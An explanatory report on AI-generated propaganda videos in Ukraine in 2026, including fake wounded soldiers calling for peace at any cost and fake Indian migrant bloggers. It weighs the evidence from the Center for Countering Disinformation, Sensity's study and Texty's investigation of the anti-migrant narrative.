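# AI-Generated Videos of Fake Wounded Soldiers and Foreign Workers in Ukraine, 2026

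## What the Center for Countering Disinformation reported in July 2026

In July 2026 the Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian government body that publishes warnings about Russian information operations, reported two sets of AI-generated videos on social media. In one set, figures who looked like wounded Ukrainian soldiers urged fellow Ukrainians to end the war on any terms. In the other, supposed Indian migrant workers talked about their lives in Ukraine like video bloggers. The Center blamed Russian propaganda for both.

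The press reported the Center's warning about fake soldier videos on Saturday, July 11. According to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026), the Center had recorded a new wave of these videos on Facebook, where recently created accounts were posting them in bulk. The makers used AI to generate the clips and presented them as appeals by wounded servicemen. The Center said they aimed to demoralize Ukrainian society, undermine trust and spread Russian propaganda.

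The migrant warning followed on the evening of July 15, also in a post on the Center's Telegram channel. LB.ua summarized it in *ЦПД попереджає про нову хвилю фейків щодо "індійських мігрантів" в Україні* (2026). The Center again warned of a "new wave" of videos, this time showing "Indian migrants" describing how they live. It said that these clips were also AI-generated and were meant to stir up xenophobia. The Center had named Facebook as the platform for the soldier videos, but LB.ua mentions only social networks for the migrant videos.

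The Center called the migrant clips the continuation of a Russian operation to inflame hostility over migration, probably referring to the activity it had warned about in May. In that earlier warning, reported on May 28 in RBC-Ukraine's *Migrant topic in Ukraine* (2026), the Center accused networks linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The May accusation is much more specific than the one in LB.ua's July report, which opens by blaming "Russian propaganda" without naming an agency.

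The Center had already warned in June of AI videos that discredited the army, which new accounts were spreading on TikTok and YouTube (LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026), a separate report of June 5), and then of AI "veterans" who called for peace at any price. On July 21, after its report on the migrant videos, the Center posted a warning on X about fake Polish soldiers. Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos of fake ‘Polish soldiers’ bashing Ukraine spark disinformation alarm* (2026) described men in uniform who criticized Ukrainians, the European Union and Poland's own government in what looked like interviews, on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. These videos use much the same method as the Ukrainian clips but are aimed at a different audience.

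### The Center and its position

The Center works under Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, according to *Russia spreading new series of AI videos imitating “street interviews with Ukrainians”* from the state news agency Ukrinform. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy chairs the council, so the Center ultimately answers to him. By November 2026 the Center's acting head was Anait Khoperia, according to InternetUA's *Росія використовує ШІ-копії відомих журналісток для поширення дезінформації* (2026).

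The Center mostly communicates with the public through short posts on Telegram, Facebook or X, in which it warns that a certain kind of fake is circulating and says what it thinks the fake is for. Ukrainian news sites turn these posts into articles within hours, as they did with both July warnings. The articles record what the Center said and when, but they do not independently confirm its claims, no matter how many outlets publish them.

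The Center is part of the Ukrainian government, which is at war and has an obvious interest in citizens distrusting videos with calls to stop fighting. Readers should therefore judge its claim that a clip is fake separately from its claims about who made the clip and why, because outsiders can test the first far more easily. The Center's warnings may still be accurate, and there is no serious doubt that Russia has used fabricated video in this war.

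### The war in the summer of 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion was in its fifth year. LB.ua reported that a missile attack on Kyiv at the start of July killed 31 people and wounded nearly 100. In war headlines listed beside its article *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026), the Taiwanese news agency CNA reported that Russia launched a record 8,150 drones in May and that the United Nations put June's casualties at a monthly high.

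In early June, Zelenskyy met the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, and their joint statement backed direct talks between Ukraine and Russia. CNA reported in a May headline that nearly 60% of Ukrainians doubted American aid would resume. By July 17, two days after the migrant warning, the defense minister's departure had led to street protests.

That summer, Ukrainians were arguing about what a settlement might look like and what they could accept, and they held a range of views. The fakes' call to end the war "at any cost" imitates one end of that argument. This makes them awkward to deal with, partly because a viewer who finds the sentiment familiar has no particular reason to look twice at the speaker. The argument continued after the summer. In November, American envoys were on their way to Berlin to talk with Zelenskyy and European leaders, according to the headlines around UNN's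 *росіяни вигадали "зізнання" бійця 104-ї бригади ТрО* (2026), an article about another fake soldier.

Ukraine conscripts men from the age of 25, according to *Fact check* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW on fake videos of weeping conscripts. The government says little about its losses. The most recent official figures in *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, were Zelenskyy's from August 2025: 46,000 soldiers killed, tens of thousands missing and 380,000 injured. With so many injured, a bandaged man in a Facebook feed is plausible, and many viewers will know someone like him. Because official figures come out so rarely, it is hard to contradict someone who claims to speak from a hospital bed about hidden losses.

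The same mobilization takes men out of the workforce, and many other Ukrainians have gone abroad. By August 2026 the country was acutely short of workers, the broadcaster TSN reported in *Цифра вражає* (2026), but no mass arrival of Indian workers had followed. The number of work permits for foreigners was still far below its pre-invasion level. Recruiting abroad was nonetheless under discussion, and opponents of the idea had rallied on Independence Square in Kyiv on May 23, according to *They're already here*, an investigation by Mikhalkov, Holovinskyi, Kelm and colleagues (2026) for the data-journalism site Texty.

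Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading anti-migrant sentiment in Ukraine* lists, among other anti-migrant messages, the complaint that the army takes Ukrainian men while foreigners take their jobs. This complaint combines the themes of both campaigns. Someone who believes it has a reason to resent both mobilization and migrants, and a fake soldier or a fake Indian blogger can be used to exploit either resentment. The similar themes don't establish whether anyone planned the two sets of July videos as a pair.

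Many Ukrainians follow the news on their phones, through Telegram channels and social networks, so the Center publishes there too. In such a feed, a ministry's statement, a newspaper's article and a clip from an account opened last week appear one after another and look much alike. Khoperia said in November, according to InternetUA, that when fakes use journalists' faces, people see a familiar face in the feed and believe the message without checking further. An invented soldier's face is unfamiliar, but his uniform and injury may have a similar effect.

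### AI-generated video, deepfake, dubbed video

News reports tend to call all of these "AI fakes" or "deepfakes", though they include at least three different things that need different checks.

- In an AI-generated video, a model has produced the whole picture and sound, so the person on screen does not exist. On May 7, 2026, for instance, a Facebook page called Soldatska Pravda ("Soldier's Truth") posted a fabricated soldier who asked what his sacrifice was for if "they" were building a third house on the French Riviera, as Euromaidan Press reported.
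- A deepfake puts false words or actions on a real person by altering or imitating that person's face or voice. Stanimirova (2026), in *Това видео с украински войник, който плаче, е създадено с изкуствен интелект*, for the Bulgarian site Factcheck.bg, found that the makers of a video of a crying "Ukrainian soldier" had used the face of a streamer who is popular in Russia and supports the war.
- A dubbed video is real footage with a new, false soundtrack, often in a synthetic voice. The Center has described Russian propagandists laying generated voice-over on genuine television reports, so that well-known journalists seem to say invented things about mobilization.

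Fact-checkers can usually expose a dubbed video or a deepfake by comparing it with an original, such as the broadcast before someone replaced the sound or other recordings of the person whose face it shows. A fully generated video has no original, so they have to rely on flaws in the clip, detection software, or what is known about the account that posted it, all of which leave more room for doubt.

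Some fakes mix the methods. Ukrinform's *Russian disinformation claims Ukraine preparing migrant benefits to 'replace' population* describes a video that used the Inter television channel's logo and part of an interview with a former head of the Chernivtsi regional administration in a story about a nonexistent policy of paying women who marry foreigners.

The Center described both sets of July videos as products of AI, which would place them in the fully generated category. I would treat that classification as somewhat tentative, because the weeping soldier also looks like an invented person to anyone who doesn't recognize the streamer.

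### The evidence behind the two warnings

The signs the Center cited for the soldier videos were that the accounts were new and posted in bulk. Those are reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone coordinated the posting, but they are weak evidence of which country that person works for, because a commercial spammer seeking clicks would also open new accounts and post in bulk. For the migrant videos, LB.ua's summary opens with the Center's judgment that AI generated them and that Russia is behind them.

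The headlines and opening paragraphs of both reports give no clip count, account names, view counts or detector results (a detector is software that estimates how likely it is that AI made a picture, voice or video). The only indication of quantity is the word "wave", which could mean a dozen clips or a thousand. Shumko (2026), in *росія завалила мережу ШІ-фейками про поранених бійців ЗСУ*, gave a count from shortly before July, crediting the Center with logging more than 120 attempts to spread such videos since January. The article appeared on Ukrainian Wall, a minor news site, and is a weak source for such an important figure.

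The Center has given more detail on other occasions. In a warning about videos that exploited the credibility of public figures, it said that deepfake detection services had indicated AI generation, and it compared the tactics with those of Matryoshka, a bot farm that passes off fakes as the work of media outlets and government agencies. Interfax-Ukraine quoted both statements. Someone else with the same clip could try to reproduce a detector's result, though that result is not proof. In November the Center exposed a fake "confession" by a soldier of the 104th Territorial Defense Brigade, and UNN's report shows that the unit's name gave journalists something to ask about.

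Evidence of Russian authorship is harder to find. When the Center warned in August of false stories about Ukrainians on Polish TikTok, InternetUA's *ЦПД заявив про хвилю фейків про українців у польському TikTok* (2026) noted that the Center had presented no technical evidence tying each account to Russian state bodies. The Center had argued instead that the campaign served Russia's interests, but that would be equally true if a Polish nationalist had made the same videos unprompted.

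Reporting from outside the Ukrainian government makes the Center's warning about soldier videos more believable. On July 17, CNA reported that specialists in recognizing AI imagery saw increasingly realistic fakes of the war circulating widely, apparently meant to make Ukrainian troops look demoralized and the front chaotic. The specialists were assessing fakes of the war in general, however, so their assessment does not confirm that the particular Facebook clips the Center warned about on July 11 were AI-generated.

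## The fake wounded soldiers and what they say

The best-described clip of a fake wounded soldier appeared on TikTok in early June 2026, about a month before the Center's Facebook warning. A man in Ukrainian army uniform with a bandaged head spent 45 seconds urging viewers not to give up their lives for politicians' ambitions. Shumko, who described the clip for Ukrainian Wall on June 24, wrote that it had drawn more than 200,000 views and that the Center had exposed it as AI-generated. The view count may be unreliable, given the source.

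The man in Shumko's account has no name, rank or unit, which is typical of the genre. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026), the Ukrainian intelligence group Molfar Intelligence Institute calls such characters "no-names", because AI can generate a face but not an identity that anyone could verify. His bandage shows viewers that he is wounded before he speaks. Shumko wrote that the makers of these clips add background noise and effects that suggest a hospital ward or a basement. A ward would also explain why the video shows no comrades or equipment, in which a soldier watching might spot mistakes.

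He accuses politicians of sacrificing soldiers' lives for their own ambitions and demands that people stop dying for them. Other characters are more explicit. Shumko listed claims that Ukrainians are fighting over ruins and that commanders are hiding enormous losses. Some of the fake soldiers described terrible conditions in captivity and called on prisoners' relatives to demand peace at any price. A similar clip, with a "wounded" female medic, spread in Facebook groups for soldiers' families, where viewers have husbands or sons in the war and a plea to end it needs little argument.

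StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, examined clips of angrier soldiers. The clips came from a Facebook page called Pravda okopiv ("Truth of the Trenches") and mostly ran about 15 seconds. The speakers alleged that the government had looted the country, that the war was profitable for Zelenskyy and that hospitals made wounded soldiers pay for treatment. Some threatened the staff of the territorial recruitment centers, the offices that carry out mobilization. Others told men to hide because peace would come in six months. StopFake does not describe these speakers as injured, but their claim about hospitals portrays the state as abandoning wounded soldiers.

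### "Peace at any cost"

The Center uses this phrase for a claim it has found in one series of videos after another. The claim is roughly that further resistance is pointless, that Ukraine's leaders keep the war going anyway, and that ordinary Ukrainians should therefore push them to accept whatever terms are available. In February, the Center warned of staged street interviews with this message. Ukrinform reported that the Center believed the interviews were meant to shift responsibility for the war onto the Ukrainian authorities and create public pressure for concessions.

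The videos' message depends mostly on the claim that the war continues because Zelenskyy profits from it. If that were true, he could end the war whenever he liked, and nobody would have to ask what Russia wants. On April 30, a TikTok account posted a video of a fabricated soldier claiming that Zelenskyy would not stop until no one was left in the trenches, the villages or the cities. Euromaidan Press reported that the clip had 425,000 views. Meanwhile, the Pravda okopiv soldiers were promising peace within six months. These predictions contradict each other, but both make army service look senseless, and someone who sees the clips weeks apart has little reason to compare them.

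The phrase "at any cost" also obscures the different conditions on which Ukrainians might want the war to end. Someone could favor an early ceasefire along the current front but still reject handing over cities that Russia has not taken, or insist on security guarantees first. The lines that Shumko and StopFake quote contain no such conditions. The closest example is in Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos*, which describes an undated series of street interviews whose characters called it "unnecessary" to retake occupied territory. They did not say what Ukraine would get in return for giving it up.

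### Why the speaker is wounded

The Ukrainian analytics firm LetsData calls such characters "synthetic authoritative figures". Euromaidan Press explained that these are AI-generated people presented as members of a trusted group to give their words a legitimacy that an anonymous post would lack. StopFake similarly said of the "soldier from the trenches" that criticism of the government looks more convincing, and seems to come from inside the country, when even soldiers are making it.

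An injury strengthens this. Ukrainians can suspect a draft-age man who calls for peace of trying to save himself, or a politician of wanting votes. A soldier maimed at the front has already suffered what the others might be avoiding, and he appears to have nothing left to gain.

The fake soldier is also hard to contradict, because an official who argued with him would seem to be lecturing a wounded man about sacrifice. The Center therefore says that he does not exist. This is the right response to the video, but it doesn't address his opinion, and a viewer can accept that the soldier is fake and still agree with him.

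The fake soldier's anonymity may even help him speak for the whole army, since a man who names no unit could belong to any of them. A real soldier would not learn from being wounded how many soldiers the whole army had lost or what Russia would accept in negotiations. The clips depend on viewers who respect the man's experience also trusting him on these subjects, about which he would know no more than they do.

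This reasoning is plausible, but neither LetsData's term nor StopFake's explanation is based on a test of whether people believe a bandaged soldier more readily than an unhurt one. Authority figures can also serve different purposes. In a TikTok video of May 1, which had 557,000 views according to Euromaidan Press, a fabricated rabbi said that draft dodgers should lose their citizenship and that Ukraine belonged to "us, real Ukrainians". The makers evidently wanted viewers to resent the rabbi, whereas they want viewers to side with the soldier.

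### How the character developed

The first AI soldiers asked for birthday or wedding congratulations rather than peace. UNN's *The CPA explained how russia uses AI and social networks* (2024) reports a warning from the Center, dated September 27, 2024, about posts with still pictures of these supposed servicemen. According to Ukrinform's *Watchdog warns Ukrainians of social media posts with AI-generated images of soldiers*, the Center worried about these harmless-looking posts because thousands of real users responded, which promoted the profiles and gathered an audience that was not very critical of what it saw. Russia could then use the profiles to spread its narratives. The Center also mentioned a criminal use, in which the posts carried malicious links disguised as urgent petitions.

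By November 2025 the fakes included videos of soldiers talking and crying. DW examined videos of tearful young conscripts on their way to the front, including one of a 23-year-old begging for help. Stanimirova found that this clip was still circulating a year later. Other fakes showed large numbers of Ukrainian troops surrendering near Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025), most of the surrender videos had captions in foreign languages, and the Center concluded that the accounts were making them for audiences abroad.

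RBC-Ukraine reported on December 19 that new TikTok videos showed soldiers at supposed front-line positions describing collapsing defenses, Russians infiltrating the flanks, chaos in their units and indifferent commanders. The Center thought the videos were mainly meant to put psychological pressure on serving soldiers and undermine trust within units, and secondarily to make civilians doubt the defense. The conscripts in earlier videos had shown only fear, but these characters gave what sounded like information, and a soldier in a neighboring sector could not always check it quickly.

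The complaints had become more practical by January 19, when the Center warned of fake soldiers talking about shortages of food and equipment, Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media*. Civilians then did much of the talking. In the February street interviews, "ordinary Ukrainians" said they wanted the war to end at any cost and blamed the authorities for preventing peace. This series targeted the public and made a political demand instead of describing the front.

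Around the same time, the Center warned of a cruder type of video. Ukrinform's *CCD warns of new wave of AI propaganda videos on social media* describes grotesquely fat members of parliament, police officers and soldiers in videos that passed for Ukrainian satire. Their contempt for soldiers is at odds with the other clips' focus on soldiers' suffering, though both types set viewers against the people running the war. The caricatures were still circulating after the videos of wounded men appeared. On July 16, Ukrainian Wall reported that the Center had seen a surge of these caricatures on TikTok.

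In May the Center described a network of anonymous TikTok accounts that used AI-generated children. UNN's *Russia scales up distribution of AI-generated manipulative videos featuring children on TikTok* reports the Center's explanation that the makers wanted soldiers to feel guilty for "leaving their families". That month, Soldatska Pravda's video of the soldier who asked about the house on the French Riviera reached more than 915,000 views, by Euromaidan Press's count. The soldier said he had not been home in two years, and was tired and bitter but apparently uninjured.

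Shumko reported on June 10 that the Center had seen a new stage of the campaign, in which fake injured veterans recounted the horrors of war, called for "reconciliation" and said that no victory was worth such sacrifices. Supposed veterans in uniform were now making the demand that civilians had made in the February interviews. By July 11, when LB.ua reported the Center's warning about Facebook, the supposed appeals by wounded servicemen had their own warning.

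The makers seem to have added new characters while keeping the old ones in use. That would be natural if several groups were making the videos, or if one group was testing many characters to see which attracted viewers. According to Shumko, the Center says the videos first showed civilians, then soldiers at the front, then wounded veterans, but the dated warnings don't quite fit that order. Videos of soldiers reporting collapse appeared in December 2025, two months before the February interviews with civilians, although the Center had by then mentioned an earlier series of "ordinary Ukrainians".

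The fake soldiers also kept changing after the July warning. On July 29, LB.ua's *РФ поширила у мережі фейкове відео де дискредитують 120-ту бригаду тероборони* (2026) reported a fake in which supposed members of the 120th Territorial Defense Brigade complained about their command. The makers now named a real unit, as they did again in November with the "confession" from the 104th. Naming a unit makes a story more believable to people who know someone in it, but the brigade can then deny the story.

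A video of a weeping or suffering soldier is not necessarily Russian propaganda. During the 2026 war with Iran, PolitiFact found similar fakes of American service members, with women in uniform sniffling to their parents and men tearfully addressing their partners. It noted that creators can earn money from viral videos through platforms' payment programs, or send viewers to websites that sell things or steal personal information. The Ukrainian birthday pictures of 2024 are as consistent with that business as with an intelligence operation. The demand for peace on any terms is harder to explain by money alone, but a creator who saw that such clips did well could copy them without any political purpose.

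### What the count of 120 covers

Shumko's article of June 24 defines the Center's figure of more than 120 in two ways. In the page title, it is the number of Russian AI fakes about wounded Ukrainian soldiers in half a year. In the body, it is the number of attempts since the start of 2026 to spread generated video "aimed at demoralizing Ukrainian society". The second, broader definition is probably the right one. In January and February, the Center and the press described videos of unhurt soldiers, street interviews and caricatures, and on June 10 Shumko herself presented the wounded veterans as a new stage, so few of the 120 could have shown wounded men.

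So the number covers all kinds of demoralizing AI videos, but not every AI fake the Center came across. The number of these videos that showed a wounded soldier is unknown. "Attempts to spread" is also ambiguous, because one clip posted by ten accounts might count as one attempt or ten.

Shumko gives a second figure of more than 40 such videos on Telegram and TikTok in May and June. If the two figures count the same sort of thing, they suggest a steady flow of about 20 a month, both over the whole period and in its last two months. According to the article, the total was growing every month, but any running total grows as new videos appear. Activity also peaks, according to the article, when the Ukrainian army is doing well, as Russia tries to make up for defeats. Shumko gives no monthly figures or battle dates to check this against.

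### Sensity's study

A larger number comes from Sensity AI, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated media. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026), published by Euronews in April 2026, reported that Sensity had found more than 1,000 similar videos of Ukrainian soldiers across social media and had identified a core set of 60 that AI had manipulated. When the Center passed the study on to Ukrainians in a Telegram post, it instead wrote that the researchers had identified "more than 1,000 synthetic videos", according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*.

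Sensity may believe that all 1,000 videos are synthetic and have picked 60 for close study, but the Euronews wording suggests that only those 60, about 6% of the total, have been established as AI-generated. Until Sensity's figures show otherwise, it is safer to count 60 confirmed fakes and treat 1,000 as the size of the pool they came from.

Sensity says it worked with intelligence services inside and outside Ukraine for a year. Its summary *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent* sorts what it saw into face swaps, fully generated people and synthetic voices, all of which it calls deepfakes. Sensity then sorted the videos by theme and by the audience it thought the makers were targeting. Neither its summaries nor the Euronews article explains how it chose the 60 videos. Sensity also has a commercial interest in the subject, and the *Cognitive Warfare* summary recommends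 automatically screening every file that intelligence analysts receive.

Its main idea is the "narrative kill chain". In military language a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Sensity's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* applies the term to persuasion and names these steps:

- manufactured identity, in which a fake person poses as a genuine soldier or civilian
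- emotional grievance
- command delegitimization, meaning attacks on the competence or honesty of those in charge
- situational hopelessness
- normalization of surrender or compliance
- cynical meaning destruction, the most nihilistic step.

Sensity argues that the makers stress different steps for three audiences. Ukrainian troops get almost all of the steps, with invented encirclements, officers who insult recruits, and videos that guide soldiers through surrender. Sensity says the makers want to wear soldiers down with doubt over a long period and don't expect mutiny. Civilians get mostly the first three steps, which are meant to erode trust in the state until people disengage. Western viewers see exhausted men or supposedly underage recruits, and are meant to conclude that supporting Ukraine is futile or morally doubtful.

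The man with the bandaged head covers several of these steps in 45 seconds. His uniform and bandage establish his identity, his reference to politicians' ambitions provides both the grievance and the attack on leaders, and his refusal to see more people die comes close to compliance. "Chain" seems slightly misleading, because viewers do not have to go through the steps in order. A list of recurring themes would describe the material equally well.

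The study supports the claim of deliberate targeting only weakly. Sensity writes that its matrix of steps and audiences "empirically demonstrates" that the makers adapt their stories to each group. But its descriptions suggest that it inferred the intended audience of at least some videos from their content. If so, finding different content for different audiences is partly a result of the method. The sample is also small, with 60 videos for 18 combinations of step and audience, or about three per combination if each video had only one theme and one audience.

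Sensity's analysis was also too early to include the wounded soldiers of June and July. It found that the makers used the later steps sparingly on Ukrainian civilians, because open nihilism might provoke a backlash. The fake soldiers in the summer clips told the general public to accept peace on any terms, which seems less restrained. The makers may have decided that a wounded speaker made the demand acceptable, or the pattern Sensity found may not hold outside its 60 videos.

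### The Polish soldiers

Ukrainian Wall reported that the Center listed AI fakes on Polish social media in its daily digest for July 20, a day before its warning about fake Polish soldiers, alongside what it called fabricated anti-Polish provocations. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that experts from NASK, Poland's state research institute for computer networks, also connected the soldier videos with a Russian-linked campaign. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence for anything more than that a Polish institution had joined the warning.

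Most of Sensity's examples for Western audiences involved fake Ukrainians, whom a Polish viewer might pity or distrust. The July videos instead showed fake Polish soldiers complaining. Poland was not fighting the war, so these characters could not point to wounds or sacrifice and relied on the uniform alone for authority. They also did not need to ask for peace, because resentment of Ukrainians could by itself weaken Polish support for Ukraine.

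### What real veterans say

The fact-checks offer much better evidence on whether the speaker exists than on whether actual wounded soldiers agree with him. StopFake, Euromaidan Press and Euronews all debunked such videos, but none quoted a wounded veteran or a veterans' organization on acceptable terms for peace. StopFake says the clips distort real public opinion, which may well be true, but its evidence is about fabricated speakers and suspicious comments and includes no survey of soldiers.

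Zelenskyy has put the number of injured at 380,000. Some of those people almost certainly want an early settlement, and some may well want one on terms that other veterans would consider a defeat. Others will feel that a bad peace would make their injuries pointless. The fake videos don't show how many people hold each view, and opinion polls on peace terms are better evidence of that than any collection of videos, real or fake.

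Real soldiers also criticize the conduct of the war in public. Five days before it reported the warning about the fake wounded, LB.ua published a piece on Dmytro Filatov, commander of the 1st Separate Assault Regiment. Its headline quoted his complaint that his regiment was offered a choice between taking men nobody needed and taking no one. Filatov made this serious charge against the mobilization system under his own name, about a problem he deals with directly. The fake soldiers go from a complaint to a demand for peace on any terms within seconds, whereas the headline quoted no such demand from Filatov.

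These videos put real wounded veterans who call for an early ceasefire in a difficult position. Their words may closely resemble a line that the Center has publicly labeled Russian propaganda, and viewers now have reason to suspect any video of a bandaged soldier. When the Center relayed Sensity's study, it warned that Russia wants people to be able to dismiss any truth as a deepfake. Ukrainians who assume that every soldier pleading for peace is AI-generated would be dismissing their own veterans in this way.

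## The fake foreigner blogs and the fear of mass labor migration

The July migrant blogs that LB.ua reported on make the speaker friendly so that viewers will resent him rather than side with him.

The speaker of this kind described in most detail appears in an earlier clip, which spread widely in May 2026. He is supposedly an Indian man who has come to Ukraine to work. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia is flooding Ukraine with fake migrant stories*, he invites his compatriots to join him, promises them jobs and good pay because "all men went to war", and adds that "there are many beautiful boys and girls here". The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media watchdog, quotes the last remark as "beautiful little girls and boys", which is much more sinister, though the difference may come from translation.

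Other posts that month turned the same point into an accusation. Kyiv Post's *Anti-Migrant Panic in Ukraine* describes some that claimed migrants would replace dying Ukrainian men as partners for Ukrainian women.

A fake blog probably provokes more anger than a direct accusation does. If a Telegram channel claims that foreigners are taking soldiers' jobs and wives, a skeptical reader can ask which foreigners, and how the channel knows. The blogger seems to answer both questions by appearing on camera. He also has no obvious reason to lie, since a man who wanted to live comfortably in Ukraine would be unlikely to anger the people around him on purpose. His remarks therefore sound like a careless admission, and viewers make the accusation themselves. His good mood makes it worse, because he treats the absence of Ukrainian men as good luck, which a soldier's wife could forgive less easily than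 a need for work.

This explanation is based on the content of the clips, and the fact-checkers who examined them did not test it on viewers. The cheerfulness can also be taken as a joke. The Kherson news site Most reported that AI photos and videos had appeared showing happy Indians beside signs with the names of settlements in the Kherson region. Ukrainians shared most of them, presumably to mock the Russian story. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake the pictures for propaganda, so it would be hard to exclude the mockery from a count of fake Indian migrants online.

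### The "Indian man" clip

The man in the May clip is real, but the footage has nothing to do with Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent traced it to a Pakistan-based TikTok account called Zohaib Atta, which posted the original in April. In the original, he does not speak English or mention Ukraine. Someone gave him a new speech, and within weeks the altered clip was circulating on X, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Ukrainians angered by the clip took him for an Indian in Ukraine, but he may well be a Pakistani filmed in Pakistan.

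Sources disagree on how the forger altered the video. The Kyiv Independent describes a man speaking English in what appears to be an AI-modified version of the original. The Institute of Mass Information says the clip had a Ukrainian soundtrack unrelated to the man's original message. If software also reshaped his mouth to fit the new words, the clip is a deepfake. Otherwise, it is a dubbed video.

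Both descriptions could be accurate for different copies. A forger might have made an English version first, and someone else might have added a Ukrainian voice-over. That would fit the story, because an Indian addressing his compatriots would not normally speak Ukrainian, but many Ukrainian viewers would want a translation. Comparing the man's lips in each copy with the April video should settle the question.

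Whoever made the July blogs kept the character from May. If the Center is right that AI generated the blogs, their maker no longer needed anyone else's footage, so fact-checkers had no original to find.

### The Chernivtsi official and other props

The fake video of Ruslan Zaparaniuk, a former head of the Chernivtsi regional administration, makes it appear that the government invited the migrants, whereas a blogger can only suggest that they have arrived. Besides the payments to women who marry foreigners, he appears to promise employment benefits for migrants and announce quotas for leadership posts in settlements where foreign citizens form a majority.

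Ukrinform found that the footage dates from November 17, 2023, when Zaparaniuk was discussing help for Ukrainians displaced by the Russian attack. He never mentioned migrants. The forgers replaced his voice with a synthetic one. The footage suited the forgery fairly well because it already showed an official explaining support for newcomers.

They were careless with the other details, getting Zaparaniuk's surname and position wrong. Ruslan Osypenko had been running the administration since January 8, 2026. Residents of the region might have noticed the errors, but viewers elsewhere in Ukraine would have had little reason to know who governed Chernivtsi.

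In June the Center debunked a photo of a poster in Mumbai that urged Indians to move to Ukraine. According to LB.ua, the Center said there had been no such campaign and the image had been made with editing software and AI. A TikTok video of "Indian migrants" washing clothes in a river in the Ivano-Frankivsk region used footage from India. Police said footage of a supposed fight there between Indian migrants and Roma residents was old and showed no foreign migrants.

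The Kyiv Independent also reported that LetsData had found AI images of migrants selling Russian flags in Kyiv, and an AI-generated rabbi who said Ukraine needed a "few more millions" of Indians. The fake rabbi evokes the antisemitic conspiracy theory that Jews organize immigration to replace the native population, which far-right movements in other countries have used for years.

### The "replacement" narrative since 2022

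These fakes all promote the same claim that the Ukrainian government is deliberately replacing its own people with foreigners while Ukrainian men are at the front. Oksana Romaniuk, director of the Institute of Mass Information, sees three older Russian narratives in it: that the authorities are betraying Ukrainians, that the West rules Ukraine, and that the army is not fighting for Ukraine's future. According to the institute, one of the stock comments StopFake collected was that the armed forces "are liberating Ukraine for the Indians".

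Disinformation accounts adapt the claim to the news. When the government tightened the rules on draft deferments for employees of strategically important companies, the accounts said the change was meant to push businesses to hire foreigners, the Kyiv Independent reported.

Texty's investigation, published on October 6, 2026, is the best evidence on how the narrative developed. The journalists downloaded data from 25 Facebook groups, 25 Facebook pages, about 300 popular Telegram channels and more than 100 YouTube channels. They searched posts from February 24, 2022 to August 15, 2026 for Ukrainian and Russian keywords such as "migrant", "labor migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the names of people mentioned in the posts and helped label each source as pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian. The journalists checked the model's results by hand.

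Ukrainians had been discussing demography and future labor needs in expert debates and interviews with academics since the start of the full-scale invasion. Texty dates the first manipulation of the subject to 2023 and its mass spread to 2024. The campaign came in waves. A few false stories would appear and die down, then the subject would return with new pretexts, speakers and platforms.

Another wave came in the autumn of 2025, when StopFake documented false claims that the government planned to bring in 10 million migrants. Judging by Texty's longer record, the campaign probably began earlier, although Ukrinform treats these claims as its start. The largest wave counted so far came in the spring of 2026. The Center for Strategic Communications, another Ukrainian government body, recorded more than 21,600 posts with anti-migrant rhetoric from about 13,800 sources between May 1 and 10. That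 average of fewer than two posts per source could come from many ordinary people suddenly discussing the same thing or from a large network of throwaway accounts.

The posts about Indians and Bangladeshis probably began before May 9, the date Kyiv Post gives for the first ones. That date is suggestive because Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War that day, but the Kyiv Independent saw the posts multiply from early spring, and the Institute of Mass Information found alarmist headlines from March.

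Texty found that the first hostile claims spread in Facebook groups and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Pro-Russian amplifiers and anonymous Ukrainian Telegram channels then helped them reach a wider public. Texty concluded that anonymous Ukrainian channels, influencers and officials were decisive in making the subject prominent, and it also named military personnel among the amplifiers. It still sees signs of a Russian information operation, and the Center goes further, blaming networks linked to the GRU. But if Texty is right, Russian accounts would have achieved much less without Ukrainians who already had large audiences.

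The study has some weaknesses on this point. The journalists say they left out anything their sample did not capture, and the sample contains no TikTok or Instagram accounts, although the "Indian man" clip circulated on both. A keyword search can also miss videos whose captions don't include the word "migrant". Sampling popular Telegram channels will also tend to make those channels look important.

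The label "Ukrainian" may also be unreliable for anonymous channels, because outsiders cannot be sure who runs them. A model can be used to classify posts by which side they favor, but not to identify who pays for them. A Russian-run channel that posed convincingly as Ukrainian might therefore count as a Ukrainian amplifier. This problem does not apply to the officials and influencers who repeated the claims under their own names.

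### The news outlets

The Institute of Mass Information examined how professional newsrooms covered the subject in the spring of 2026. It found that most used emotional headlines that often had little to do with the articles, while a minority, including NV, Radio Liberty and Apostrophe, explained why the panic had no real basis. The institute gives examples and screenshots but no count of outlets or articles, so "most" is its own judgment.

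Its examples are persuasive. In May the broadcaster TSN ran a headline about an "assault force" of migrant workers near Kyiv. The story was based on a clip from an anonymous social media source showing about 13 men with suitcases, and the article itself said the situation was less alarming than it looked. Channel 24 announced that migrants from Bangladesh were "already flooding" Ukraine, based on 599 work permits. UNIAN shared a TSN report that showed foreigners in fields and factories without saying where the footage was filmed. The expert in that report calmly described a company trial with five men and two women.

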